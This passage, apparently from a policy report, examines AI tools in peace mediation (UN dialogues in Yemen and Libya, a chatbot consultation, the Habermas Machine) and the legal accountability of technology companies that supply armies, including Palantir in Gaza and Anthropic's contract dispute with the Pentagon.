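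The percentages describe only the participants, not Yemenis as a whole. Yemeni and international organisations helped choose the participants, most of whom worked in civil society. Women made up 30 to 35 percent. Only 57 percent lived inside the country, mainly in Sana'a, Aden and Taiz. Griffiths acknowledged the method's limits "in terms of reach and representation".

Two participants interviewed for OSESGY's *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen* praised the anonymity, and one said it had let people talk freely. But the journalist Ahmed Baider had to keep refreshing the page on a slow connection. Muna Luqman, who founded an aid group, left most of the open questions unanswered because the next question arrived too soon. Software that groups free-text answers is most useful for open questions, so the hurried format made the software less useful.

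The UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL) says it held a first dialogue with about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30 on 16 October 2020, two days before a youth track of the peace talks opened. Its acting head, Stephanie Williams, questioned another 1,000 Libyans in January 2021. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reports that 76 percent wanted national elections on 24 December that year and 69 percent wanted a unified interim executive before then. Every participant supported the October 2020 ceasefire, which suggests that few of the people likely to break it took part.

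About half of those who signed on to the Libyan conversations had stopped writing answers by the end, according to a Washington Post article carried by Chitral News. The article adds that operators can adjust the data so that rival factions count about equally. This can change the result. Suppose a proposal is supported by 80 percent of 700 participants from one faction and 20 percent of 300 from another. The raw result is 62 percent in favour. If both factions count equally, it is 50 percent, and the envoy can no longer report a majority. Choosing which figure is fairer is a political decision, even if it looks like a software setting.

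Wählisch and Kufus report that Williams took the findings to the negotiating parties and included them in briefings to the UN Security Council. According to ICIP's *Peace in the Digital Age* (2025), she has described how AI summaries helped pressure Libya's political class to acknowledge public opinion. The dialogues gave her an argument, but there is no evidence that they changed what Libya's leaders did. A UN-backed forum did choose a unified interim executive in February 2021, but its advisory committee had been working on how to do so before the January dialogue. The election planned for that December never took place. In a UN survey in early 2026, 90 percent of respondents still said elections were necessary, and 79 percent thought the people in power were unwilling to allow them.

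Altiok is harsher in *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*. He interviewed participants from both countries and, in preliminary findings, reports that the dialogues worsened the effects of unequal internet access, raised new privacy concerns and violated the principle of doing no harm. Interviews are good evidence of what participants feared but weaker evidence of whether anyone was harmed.

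### A chatbot for young Yemenis

Between January and March 2025 the Finnish peace organisation CMI tried a slower format, using a WhatsApp chatbot to consult 150 young people on a vision of Yemen in 2040 as a federal democratic republic. Yemen's main parties had agreed on the vision largely without young people, which threatened its legitimacy in a country where 69 percent of the population is under 30. *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026) describes the consultation. Kufus is an adviser at CMI.

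The chatbot asked ten open questions in Yemeni Arabic, and participants answered whenever they had a connection. The completion rate was 94 percent. About 60 percent of the answers were voice messages, which OpenAI's Whisper model transcribed. Talk to the City, an open-source tool, then sorted the translated answers into themes and extracted 1,742 arguments, each linked to the participant's own words so that staff could check it.

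Checking the software's output mattered because it sometimes confused federalism with decentralisation, a serious mistake in a country whose national dialogue of 2013–14 collapsed partly over federalism. Translation also lost the nuance of some political terms until staff corrected them.

Although 77 percent of participants viewed the vision favourably, the group split almost evenly on whether reconciliation was possible before a political settlement, whether foreign involvement helped, and whether democracy or stability should come first. These results were more useful for negotiators than near-unanimous support for paying salaries. CMI sent the findings to the participants and to the party representatives working on the vision. It is unknown whether the parties changed anything as a result.

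The participants came from 17 governorates, but the parties had nominated them, so young people without party ties were mostly missing. Many people in rural areas with poor connections were also missing.

This small consultation also depended on several large companies. It used Meta's WhatsApp, the messaging service Twilio, Google's Firebase database and a model from OpenAI. CMI collected no names and stored the answers on servers in Europe. But WhatsApp cannot deliver a message without a phone number, so Meta and probably Twilio had to handle the participants' numbers whether or not CMI kept them. Google is an American company, so an American order may still reach data stored in Europe.

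### Analysing what negotiators say

Mediators also have to keep track of the parties' positions, which may shift over years of meetings. For *Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* (2022), Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter worked with a mediation team that supported the UN envoy. The team gave them its notes from 14 dialogue sessions in 2018 and 2019, which total 177,789 words.

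One tool sorted the notes by issue, a job that had previously taken several researchers weeks. Another estimated how far apart the parties were. It used BERT, a small open language model that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar language get similar lists. The researchers compared the lists with a standard measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|),

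where *a* and *b* are the lists for two parties. The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom removes the effect of each list's overall size. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have no direction in common.

This measures language rather than political positions, so a party that wants a presidential council and a party that rejects one may appear close together because they use almost the same words. The estimates were also unstable. Changing a tenth of a party's text could move its position by about as much as the gaps between parties. Arana-Catania and colleagues therefore recommend the charts only as prompts for the mediators' own thinking. The mediators liked the tools but had not yet tried them on new negotiations, because talks had stopped around the end of the project.

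Current language models are much better than BERT at distinguishing support from opposition, so a mediation team could now get a better analysis of the same notes. But the notes are still hard to obtain. Mediators usually keep records of negotiations confidential, if they make any, and very few researchers have analysed real ones.

Hirblinger explains why this is unlikely to change. Mediators treat their expertise as guild knowledge, and their power comes partly from what they choose not to disclose. Much of what they need to know, such as the least a leader would accept, comes up only in private conversations. A model can't learn it from public statements, which leaders may have written to mobilise supporters or mislead opponents.

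He also argued that machines were suited to narrow, clearly defined tasks, whereas parties to a war often disagree even about what caused it. That argument is less convincing now that general models can summarise, compare and draft on almost any subject. His suggestion that mediators use machines to show each party how the other understands the conflict, rather than to judge which side is right, is still sensible. Both parties would help interpret the results. This would suit a conflict that models describe differently in different languages, because the exercise would examine those differences.

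### The Habermas Machine

A Google DeepMind experiment tested whether AI could draft statements of common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2024 and named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to pick a winner in a simulated election. Participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

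The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. Wählisch and Kufus note that participants also found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more impartial.

A preference of 56 to 44 is a modest lead, and the human mediators were not professionals. The participants also had little to lose, since none of them had to give up territory, disarm or explain a concession to armed supporters. The method relies on honest opinions, and a negotiator might pull the winning draft in his or her own direction by exaggerating an objection. Wählisch and Kufus add that peace dialogues are often meant to build trust and mutual recognition, which parties cannot hand over to software. A tool like this may be most useful when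 both sides already want an agreement but are stuck on the wording.

Some drafting help does not require private opinions. Akord.ai, a chatbot from the organisation Conflict Dynamics International, answers questions from an archive of Sudanese political agreements and guidance on peacebuilding. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) reports that the chatbot was trained on 1,500 documents about Sudan. A mediator could use it to find out how power was shared in earlier agreements, but not what today's parties might accept.

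### What it costs to read 100,000 answers

Suppose a mediator consults 100,000 people and each gives a 200-token answer. A token is a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long, so each answer is about 150 words. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 in October 2026 at $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. The calculation below assumes that the mediator sends each answer to the model separately, with 300 tokens of instructions, and gets back a 50-token summary.

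| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20 million | $2 | $40 |
| Instructions | 30 million | $2 | $60 |
| Summaries | 5 million | $10 | $50 |
| Total | 55 million | | $150 |

Anthropic charges half as much for work that can wait, which would cut the bill to $75. Its more powerful Claude Fable 5.1 would cost $750 at the normal rate. OpenAI charges the same $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, so the result does not depend on one supplier's price.

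The 100,000 answers contain about 15 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 1,000 hours to read them all, or about six months of full-time work. Even checking 2 percent of the answers by hand would take 20 hours of reading, and paying for that time could easily cost more than the model.

Real consultations have been much smaller. By Kufus's averages, the 150 young Yemenis produced about 375,000 words, which Sonnet 5.5 could read once for about a dollar. It could read all the notes from the 14 negotiating sessions for about 50 cents. A mediator would pay more for transcription, translation and staff, but computing costs do not prevent peace organisations from analysing text.

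Such low prices also limit a supplier's leverage. Wählisch and Kufus report that partnering with Remesh significantly lowered the UN's costs but left it with a proprietary product it could not fully adapt. If Remesh withdrew, the UN could turn to open-source tools such as Talk to the City or Pol.is, which groups participants by how they vote on each other's statements. These tools need skilled staff and servers, so they could replace Remesh in a crisis only if the UN had prepared them beforehand.

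Fear is harder to overcome than cost. Wählisch and Kufus cite research from Myanmar, where cyber units linked to the military infiltrated activists' online forums, tracked peace dialogues and used participants' data to retaliate. In Libya, nearly 6,000 people answered the UN's online survey in early 2026. UNSMIL's *Structured Dialogue drew on ideas from thousands of Libyans* reports that 67 percent of them thought people avoided discussing politics online mainly because they feared arrest or reprisals. The survey probably missed many of the people who were too frightened to answer it.

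An open-weight model on a peace organisation's own machines would keep the answers away from a model company. It would not protect a participant whose phone the police had seized. The organisation would also need people who could run the system securely, and finding hosts and money for such systems is a separate problem.

A lack of language data is another constraint. The UN helped build Lisan, a collection of text in Yemeni, Sudanese, Iraqi and Libyan Arabic, because large technology companies had neglected these dialects. Commercial models have since improved, and Wählisch and Kufus point to an Arabic model from the French company Mistral. But people without internet access still cannot send answers for a model to analyse. In Colombia at the end of 2020, about two-thirds of people in cities had steady internet access, compared with less than a quarter in the countryside.

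Monitoring can require far more computing power than analyzing text, because software may have to process live video from many places. Even then, the images may be harder to get than the computing power, as the satellite restrictions of 2026 showed.

### Palantir and the Gaza ceasefire

The US-led Civil-Military Coordination Center in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel, monitors the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 and coordinates aid. Drop Site News' *Palantir's AI Is Already Playing a Major Role in Tracking Gaza Aid* (2026) reported in February that the American data analysis company Palantir had a permanent desk there. Three diplomatic sources inside the centre told Drop Site News that Palantir supplied the technology for tracking aid delivery and distribution.

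A photograph from November 2025 shows Gaia, an application that Palantir markets as a way to "bring the battlefield into view", on a screen at the centre, next to maps and images of Gaza. The reports do not show that Palantir's software decides whether either side has broken the ceasefire. However, the ceasefire terms included aid deliveries, so whoever counts them helps establish whether Israel is complying.

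Palantir also works for one of the parties. In January 2024 it partnered with Israel's defence ministry to supply technology for war-related missions, according to Who Profits, a research group that campaigns against corporate involvement in Israel's occupation of Palestinian land. Such a supplier might pass information to its other customer, or design the system around what that customer wants to see. There is no public evidence that Palantir has done either at the centre.

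Suspicion can make a monitor less useful even if the supplier behaves perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one party thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its opponent has broken a ceasefire, and then the monitor reports no violation. Assume also that the monitor never raises false alarms. If the party believes that the monitor catches 90 percent of violations, the remaining chance that the opponent cheated is

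(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = about 9 percent.

If the party suspects that the supplier favours the opponent and that the monitor would catch only half the violations, the chance is (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5), or about 33 percent. A commander might hold fire at 9 percent and retaliate at 33 percent. The calculation uses only the party's belief about the monitor's accuracy, not the true accuracy.

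Strict neutrality may still be too high a standard. Hirblinger notes that mediators often have ties to the parties or to foreign powers, and that insiders can be good at understanding a party's viewpoint. The United States brokered the Gaza ceasefire although it is Israel's closest ally. A government may also refuse to admit any monitoring company it doesn't already trust. A supplier that favors one side is easier to accept if the other side can check its work, which requires access to the underlying images and records as well as the conclusions. For aid to Gaza, the UN's own records could provide a second count to compare with Palantir's.

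Other companies sell to peace organisations and to businesses with interests in the same conflicts. Transcend offers AI conflict analysis to the United Nations and to private companies, according to WTOP's *How AI is helping groups in conflict zones*. Its founder gave the example of a mining company that might find child workers in its African supply chain and want to "make sure it's quiet and taken care of". A UN envoy might want the same finding made public. Hala Systems, another private company, has worked on AI for monitoring ceasefires in Yemen and Ukraine, according to the University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker*. Before hiring such a firm, a mediator would need to know who its other customers are and whether they can see the same data.

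### Inspecting privately owned data centres

If governments agreed to limit the development of AI, monitors would have to inspect the companies' machines as well as use their services. Such an agreement might forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without permission. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run, so about 32,000 of them could reach the limit in 90 days. Those chips would represent less than 1 percent of the computing power that Google is estimated to own.

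A satellite can photograph a data centre, and the local grid operator can measure its electricity use. Neither can show whether 32,000 chips in a building that holds 500,000 are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to go inside, count the chips and examine records of which ones worked together and for how long. They might also rerun a sample of the recorded work to check that the records were genuine.

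Companies would have good reasons to object to inspections, since the records could reveal their models' design or their customers' data. Cloud companies often cannot see what their customers are doing, as Microsoft found with Unit 8200. The state where the data centre is located would have to give inspectors a legal right to enter, and the owner's home state might have to order the company to cooperate.

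The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by letting international inspectors into private chemical plants while allowing limits on what they see to protect trade secrets. AI inspectors could work under similar limits, but they would need their own means of checking the records, since relying on the company's monitoring software would mean trusting the company under inspection.

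## Who answers for a supplier's decisions

Inspectors who caught a company breaking an AI agreement would still need somebody with the power to act on their findings. Accountability for any decision a supplier makes in a war likewise depends on who may make it, who can find out about it and who can impose a consequence, and these are usually different people.

Microsoft disabled services for Unit 8200 after journalists found out what the unit was storing, and no court or regulator is publicly known to have penalised anyone. In the dispute over Anthropic's contract terms, the Department of War knew exactly what the company had decided and punished it within days. This is the heaviest known penalty for a supplier's military decisions since 2025, and it fell on a company for limiting a service rather than for providing one.

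A severe law achieves little if nobody discovers the violations. As a hypothetical example, suppose a court could fine a company $500 million for helping an army break the law. If outsiders discover one in ten such cases and a court has jurisdiction over one in five of those, the company's expected cost is 0.1 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $10 million. Doubling the rate of discovery would raise that expected cost as much as doubling the fine.

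### What the law asks of a supplier

Several sets of rules each cover part of what a technology company may do for or to an army, but no single law governs all of it.

| Rules | Who is bound | Giving a service | Limiting it | Ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | States | A state answers for unlawful acts it told the company to commit | Same | Same |
| Laws of war | Parties to the conflict, and individuals whose acts are linked to it | Staff must not commit violations | No duty to limit lawful use | No general duty to continue |
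| UN Guiding Principles | Nobody; a voluntary standard | Check for likely abuses, more closely in a war | Use any influence to prevent abuse | Weigh the harm that leaving would do |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | Individuals | Managers must not assist in crimes | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| EU AI Act | Companies and users, except for purely military or national security systems | Nothing for excluded systems | Same | Same |
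| Council of Europe AI convention | States that join | Nothing for national defence | Same | Same |

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the standard rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state answers for a company's conduct if the company acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, but financial support is not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not hold the United States responsible for all their abuses, because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

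Under these rules, Ukraine might well be responsible if its Starlink white list led to an unlawful result, since its ministry told SpaceX which terminals to keep connected. The American request to withhold satellite images of the Iran war is a harder case. A request that a company may freely refuse looks less like an instruction, so asking informally may help a government avoid legal responsibility as well as court review. However, withholding images doesn't clearly break any international rule, and a state is responsible only for conduct that breaks one.

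A state also has duties when it has not instructed a company to act. Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *From hackers to tech companies*, point out that states must try to prevent violations of the laws of war by civilians within their jurisdiction, including technology companies' staff. Three of the paper's authors are lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these laws. This duty gives the home state a reason to watch what its companies do abroad, but it requires only a reasonable effort to prevent violations.

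### When staff and equipment become targets

The laws of war protect a company's civilian staff from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three tests, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other.

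An engineer who replaces failed disks in a data centre that an army rents would normally not meet the test of direct harm, so the enemy must not attack her. An engineer who helps a drone unit steer a particular attack might meet all three tests. If in doubt, an attacker must presume that a person is a protected civilian.

A data centre becomes a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would give the enemy a definite military advantage at the time. The attacker must still weigh that advantage against the expected harm to civilians, such as patients whose hospital keeps its records there. Rodenhäuser and colleagues therefore recommend that companies separate military customers' equipment from civilian customers' as far as feasible. Separation costs more because cloud companies keep prices down by sharing machines among customers.

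Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that these rules are clearest when the staff and equipment are in a country at war. If a company serves a warring army from a data centre in a neutral country, the enemy would first need a legal basis for using force there. The full report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy (2025) found that companies had served warring parties while "at times unaware of the risks to company assets, staff, and customers".

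A company that cuts off a service may also harm civilians. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that digital operations have disabled essential services in recent wars. A hospital that loses its records because a supplier closed an account may suffer much the same harm, even though the supplier isn't attacking anyone. According to The Record, the ICRC has advised technology companies that their voluntary measures should not disrupt health care or humanitarian aid. The advice carries no penalty. To follow it, a supplier would have to find out who else depends on an account before closing it, which is difficult for a company that cannot see what its customers do.

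### Voluntary standards and personal guilt

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer the most direct guidance on what a supplier should do. Under them, a company should look for abuses that it may cause, contribute to or be linked to through its customers. If it finds one, it should use its leverage, defined as its ability to change the harmful practice. If it has too little, it should try to gain more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whether leaving would itself harm people's rights. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company should see a change or leave.

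Under these principles, Microsoft should have investigated before 2022 how Unit 8200, an intelligence agency, planned to use so much storage, and made the sale conditional on the answer. Limiting a service is usually the middle step between doing nothing and ending the relationship. Microsoft's decision to disable some of the unit's services but keep the ministry as a customer fits that sequence, though it came about three years late. No court enforces the principles, but a national law or a contract can make parts of them binding.

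The International Criminal Court can try only people, so its prosecutors could charge a Microsoft manager but not Microsoft. Under the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, a person who provides the means for a crime is guilty if they acted to facilitate it. Another provision covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a group's crime knowing that the group intends to commit it. A sales manager who wanted only the revenue would be hard to convict under the first provision. The second could apply to a manager who renewed the contract after reading credible reports of war crimes, although prosecutors would still have to link the service to a particular crime.

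The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over crimes on its members' territory even if the suspect comes from elsewhere. Ukraine is a member and the court treats Palestine as one, so an American manager's nationality would not be a complete defence. There is no public record of the court charging a technology executive. The United States rejects the court's authority over Americans and has already sanctioned court officials, so it might respond to such a charge with more sanctions.

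### The military exclusions

The EU AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a developer sells the same general model to the public and to an army, the Act still covers the public version, and the developer has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. A version made only for national security customers, as Claude Gov was in the United States, would probably be excluded.

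An excluded system can come under the Act if its use changes. If a European aid agency took over an army's mapping software to track food deliveries, the Act would apply to that use, but it would not require the supplier to keep the software running in a crisis.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defence. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The convention requires each state to address the risks from private companies but lets it choose how. A supplier's duties would therefore come from the law of each state that joins, and a state could impose none on military suppliers.

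Supporters of these exclusions can argue that armed forces already have to obey the laws of war, and that publishing details of a military system would help an enemy. These are good reasons not to publish a targeting system's specifications, but they don't justify preventing an independent body from examining the specifications in secret, as parliamentary committees do with intelligence agencies in some countries.

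### Why outsiders struggle to find out

Contracts should show who may stop a service and on what grounds, but governments and suppliers rarely publish them in full. The Nimbus, OpenAI and Google contracts are examples of this.

A supplier often can't report much about how customers use its product, even if it wants to publish everything, because, like Microsoft and Anthropic, it does not see their files or prompts. This protects military secrets and, with other customers, ordinary people's privacy. It also lets a company say truthfully that it has found no evidence of abuse.

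Responsibility is harder to trace when several companies contribute to one system. An example would be a strike that kills civilians after an army's AI system recommends the target.

| Participant | Probably knows | Probably doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model | What the army asked the model |
| Cloud company | How much computing and storage the army used | What the data contained |
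| Software contractor | How the model fits into the targeting system | Why the commander approved the strike |
| Army | The target, the order and the result | Why the model gave that answer |

An investigator would need evidence from all four parties, and each could truthfully blame a gap on another. The exclusion of Anthropic showed how far one supplier's product can spread through such chains. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations told the Washington court that many of their members include Claude in products they sell to the government or use it to help create those products. The exclusion applies to anything a contractor uses to perform a covered contract. The associations said contractors had spent weeks trying to work out whether they had to re-engineer their products. Much of the confusion came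 from the government's shifting statements, but a victim's lawyer would have to trace the same chains without the contractors' records.

Asking questions can also be risky for a supplier. When an Anthropic executive asked about an operation, the department held it against the company. Yet a company can hardly carry out the checks in the UN Guiding Principles if it is not allowed to ask how an army uses its product.

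### What reporters, staff, investors and UN experts have achieved

Journalists have had the clearest success, because their reports prompted Microsoft's second review and the cut-off that followed. Reports on Nimbus revealed important terms of the contract but led to no known change in it. Press investigations seem to work best when a company can act on its own and would lose little by doing so.

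Employees can supply the leaks that investigations depend on, but protest has become riskier for them. In 2018 protests by Google staff led the company to let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video expire. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Microsoft dismissed several employees that year over protests against its work for Israel, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith, in August. A month later it disabled the Israeli unit's services. The protests probably made the issue harder to ignore, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the press reports at the time.

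Shareholders have achieved less. Before Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, Norway's sovereign wealth fund said it would support a proposal for a report on the risks of operating in countries with significant human rights concerns, but shareholders rejected the proposal. Such proposals are normally advisory even when they pass. A large investor that sells its shares in protest gives up its vote and changes little unless many others follow.

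UN experts can investigate and publish but can't fine anyone or compel a company to hand over documents. In mid-2025 Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, named Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir in a report on companies she accused of supporting Israel's conduct. She urged prosecutors to investigate executives. The United States imposed sanctions on her in July. None of the four companies is known to have ended a contract because of her report. Prosecutors may still use such reports years later.

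Complaints under ordinary law may have more effect, because regulators can impose fines. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties based its complaint about Microsoft and Israel on European data protection law, under which the maximum fine is 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Few of the law's drafters had war in mind, but it applies to much of the data that companies store in Europe.

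### Should a company be able to refuse?

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, argues that only accountable officials should set the terms of war. Its senior fellow Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can remove a chief executive. A supplier may also know little about the operation it is blocking.

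When Elon Musk made decisions about Starlink in 2022, he may have judged the risk of nuclear escalation correctly, but nobody had elected him to make that judgement, and the Ukrainians who depended on Starlink could not overrule him.

The argument is weaker against terms that officials have already accepted, as the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two prohibitions. If an accountable official signs a contract that rules out a certain use, the limit has some democratic authority. New officials may want different terms, which justifies ending the contract and replacing the supplier, but not punishing it unless the service has become so essential that the military can't replace it in time. The Pentagon set a deadline for removing Claude, so it seems to have thought it could do without it.

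Accountability to voters also requires that voters can find out what officials do. When both a contract and its use are classified, voters have little to judge. American elections also do not make anyone answerable to people in Gaza, Iran or Ukraine, who bear most of the consequences.

Civil liberties groups counter that a company's refusal can check abuses that the law permits. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in the Washington case with a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that American statutes let agencies buy data about Americans from commercial brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. It adds that intelligence agencies interpret constitutional protections narrowly and that the means of enforcing existing protections are weak. If this is right, "any lawful use" includes a great deal of domestic surveillance,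 and a supplier's ban on mass surveillance gives people protection that the law does not.

Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now argued that technology companies are never neutral in armed conflicts, at a June 2025 panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #255 Update Required Fixing Tech Sectors Role in Conflict* (2025). In her view, a company that simply fills an army's order for cloud services has made a choice just as much as one that refuses.

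A refusal is a weak check when the government has many suppliers. Suppose each supplier independently refuses an abusive request 70 percent of the time. Two suppliers would both refuse 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and four would all refuse only 24 percent of the time. OpenAI's quick agreement with the department shows that one refusal may achieve little.

The same reasoning applies to refusals that the public would regret. A single dominant supplier can block a necessary operation as well as an abusive one, and competition makes both harder to block. People who want companies to check the state therefore have a reason to accept market concentration, which many of them dislike.

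The two sides agree on more than they suggest. Thayer would let a company decline business, and Anthropic did not claim a right to direct operations. They disagree about the limits a company keeps after the military has come to depend on it. A sensible compromise would let suppliers set limits openly before signing but require them to give customers enough notice to prepare a substitute before ending a service. Emergencies would remain difficult, because a company that discovers its product is being used to help commit atrocities would have to choose between honoring the notice period and stopping at once.

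### Limits set by legislatures

A third view is that elected legislatures should set the limits on military use of AI, rather than leaving them to the judgment of companies or ministers. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (October 2026) asks Congress to include such limits in the fiscal year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy.

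The previous year's act took a smaller step. According to Lawfare, it gave Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the department's legal analysis. That helps Congress learn what the department has decided but doesn't itself forbid anything.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much fuller set of rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. The weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses, and could not use AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

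O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, added a provision to a defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, so legal limits have support in both parties.

The committee's rules would settle only part of the dispute with Anthropic, because they would not write its two prohibitions fully into law. They largely endorse lethal autonomous weapons as long as people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from an existing Pentagon directive and has never been clearly defined. The rules are also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. But they would change what "any lawful use" covers for every supplier,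 because a use that Congress forbids would no longer be lawful.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) assigns responsibility in more detail. The bill covers "high-consequence" uses of AI, which include autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting, and cyber operations outside the department's own systems.

| Question | Gillibrand's proposal |
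|---|---|
| Who may decide? | An official at least as senior as an under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve each use in writing |
| Who can find out? | The armed services committees of both chambers, normally 15 days before a new category of use begins, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances |
| What must the department tell them? | The purpose, the tests, the safeguards and the people accountable for decisions |
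| What records must exist? | Logs good enough for an investigation after the event |

The bill also defines incidents at suppliers, such as the theft of a model or dangerous behaviour that the company had not disclosed. Congress would have a named official to question about a given use. Outsiders would learn much less, because the committees would often receive classified information that they could not share.

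Other proposals would change the balance between the department and its suppliers. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House bill would let the department ban and remove certain AI platforms, and would create a programme for reporting AI incidents. The Senate bill would require competition among suppliers of models and cloud services and guard against dependence on one vendor. If that worked, the department could replace a supplier sooner, which would reduce the supplier's leverage and make its refusal a weaker check on the department.

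To enforce its measures, the committee would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in how well the Senate's measures would protect civilians. By mid-October, the House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Both chambers must agree on a single text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it.

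A legislature can also act slowly or permit what it should forbid. American rules would not limit how a foreign army uses an American company's cloud unless Congress applied them to exports.

### How companies shape the rules they answer to

Companies help write these rules. They have expertise that legislators need, but they also have money at stake. For instance, they negotiated with the administration and got a shorter review period for new models.

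Companies often argue that regulation would hand victory to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google likewise said that policy decisions would settle a global competition. Abiri thinks the argument fails even if the goal is to beat China, because rivals copy advances so quickly that a few months of extra speed give no lasting lead. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. But that gap doesn't measure how many months ahead a country is, and a country may value even a short lead if a war could break out during it.

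These quotations show what companies asked for, but not that governments acted because of it, since many politicians already feared China. The defeat of one large proposal suggests that the industry's influence has limits. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters also defended by invoking the race with China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The companies also disagreed with each other, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban.

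The way a rule measures danger may give companies more influence. Gupta and Reddie criticise rules that treat the computing power behind a model as a sign of how dangerous it is (*The LLM Mirage*, 2026). President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under such rules, officials need information from the few companies that own most of the computing power, and those companies help decide what evidence exists and which risks get attention. Large companies can also afford the paperwork better than small ones.

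Gupta and Reddie also describe how a rule's purpose can shift. In January 2025 the Commerce Department set limits on exports of chips and models to most countries. Four months later, under a new administration, the department said it would withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. It did not address whether the limits had made weapons harder to build. Companies may have influenced the decision, but a new president who disliked his predecessor's rules might have withdrawn them anyway. It is also odd to see computing thresholds as favoring the largest companies, since those companies are the first to cross them.

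The criticism is more convincing for weapons. Ukraine's army uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on cheap chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. A threshold that covered only the largest models would miss all of them. Gupta and Reddie would instead define weaponisation by what a system can do and what its users intend. Their definition is more closely tied to the harm, but intent is hard to prove, and the definition is broad enough to include "psychological harm", which could cover a lot of ordinary propaganda.

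Gillibrand's bill combines the two approaches. Its definition of a covered supplier includes only companies that provide large or general-purpose models the defence secretary has designated, so the maker of a small drone-guidance model would usually not be covered. The drone would still need a senior official's written approval if it could choose and attack targets without further human input.

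## Publicly owned computing and models

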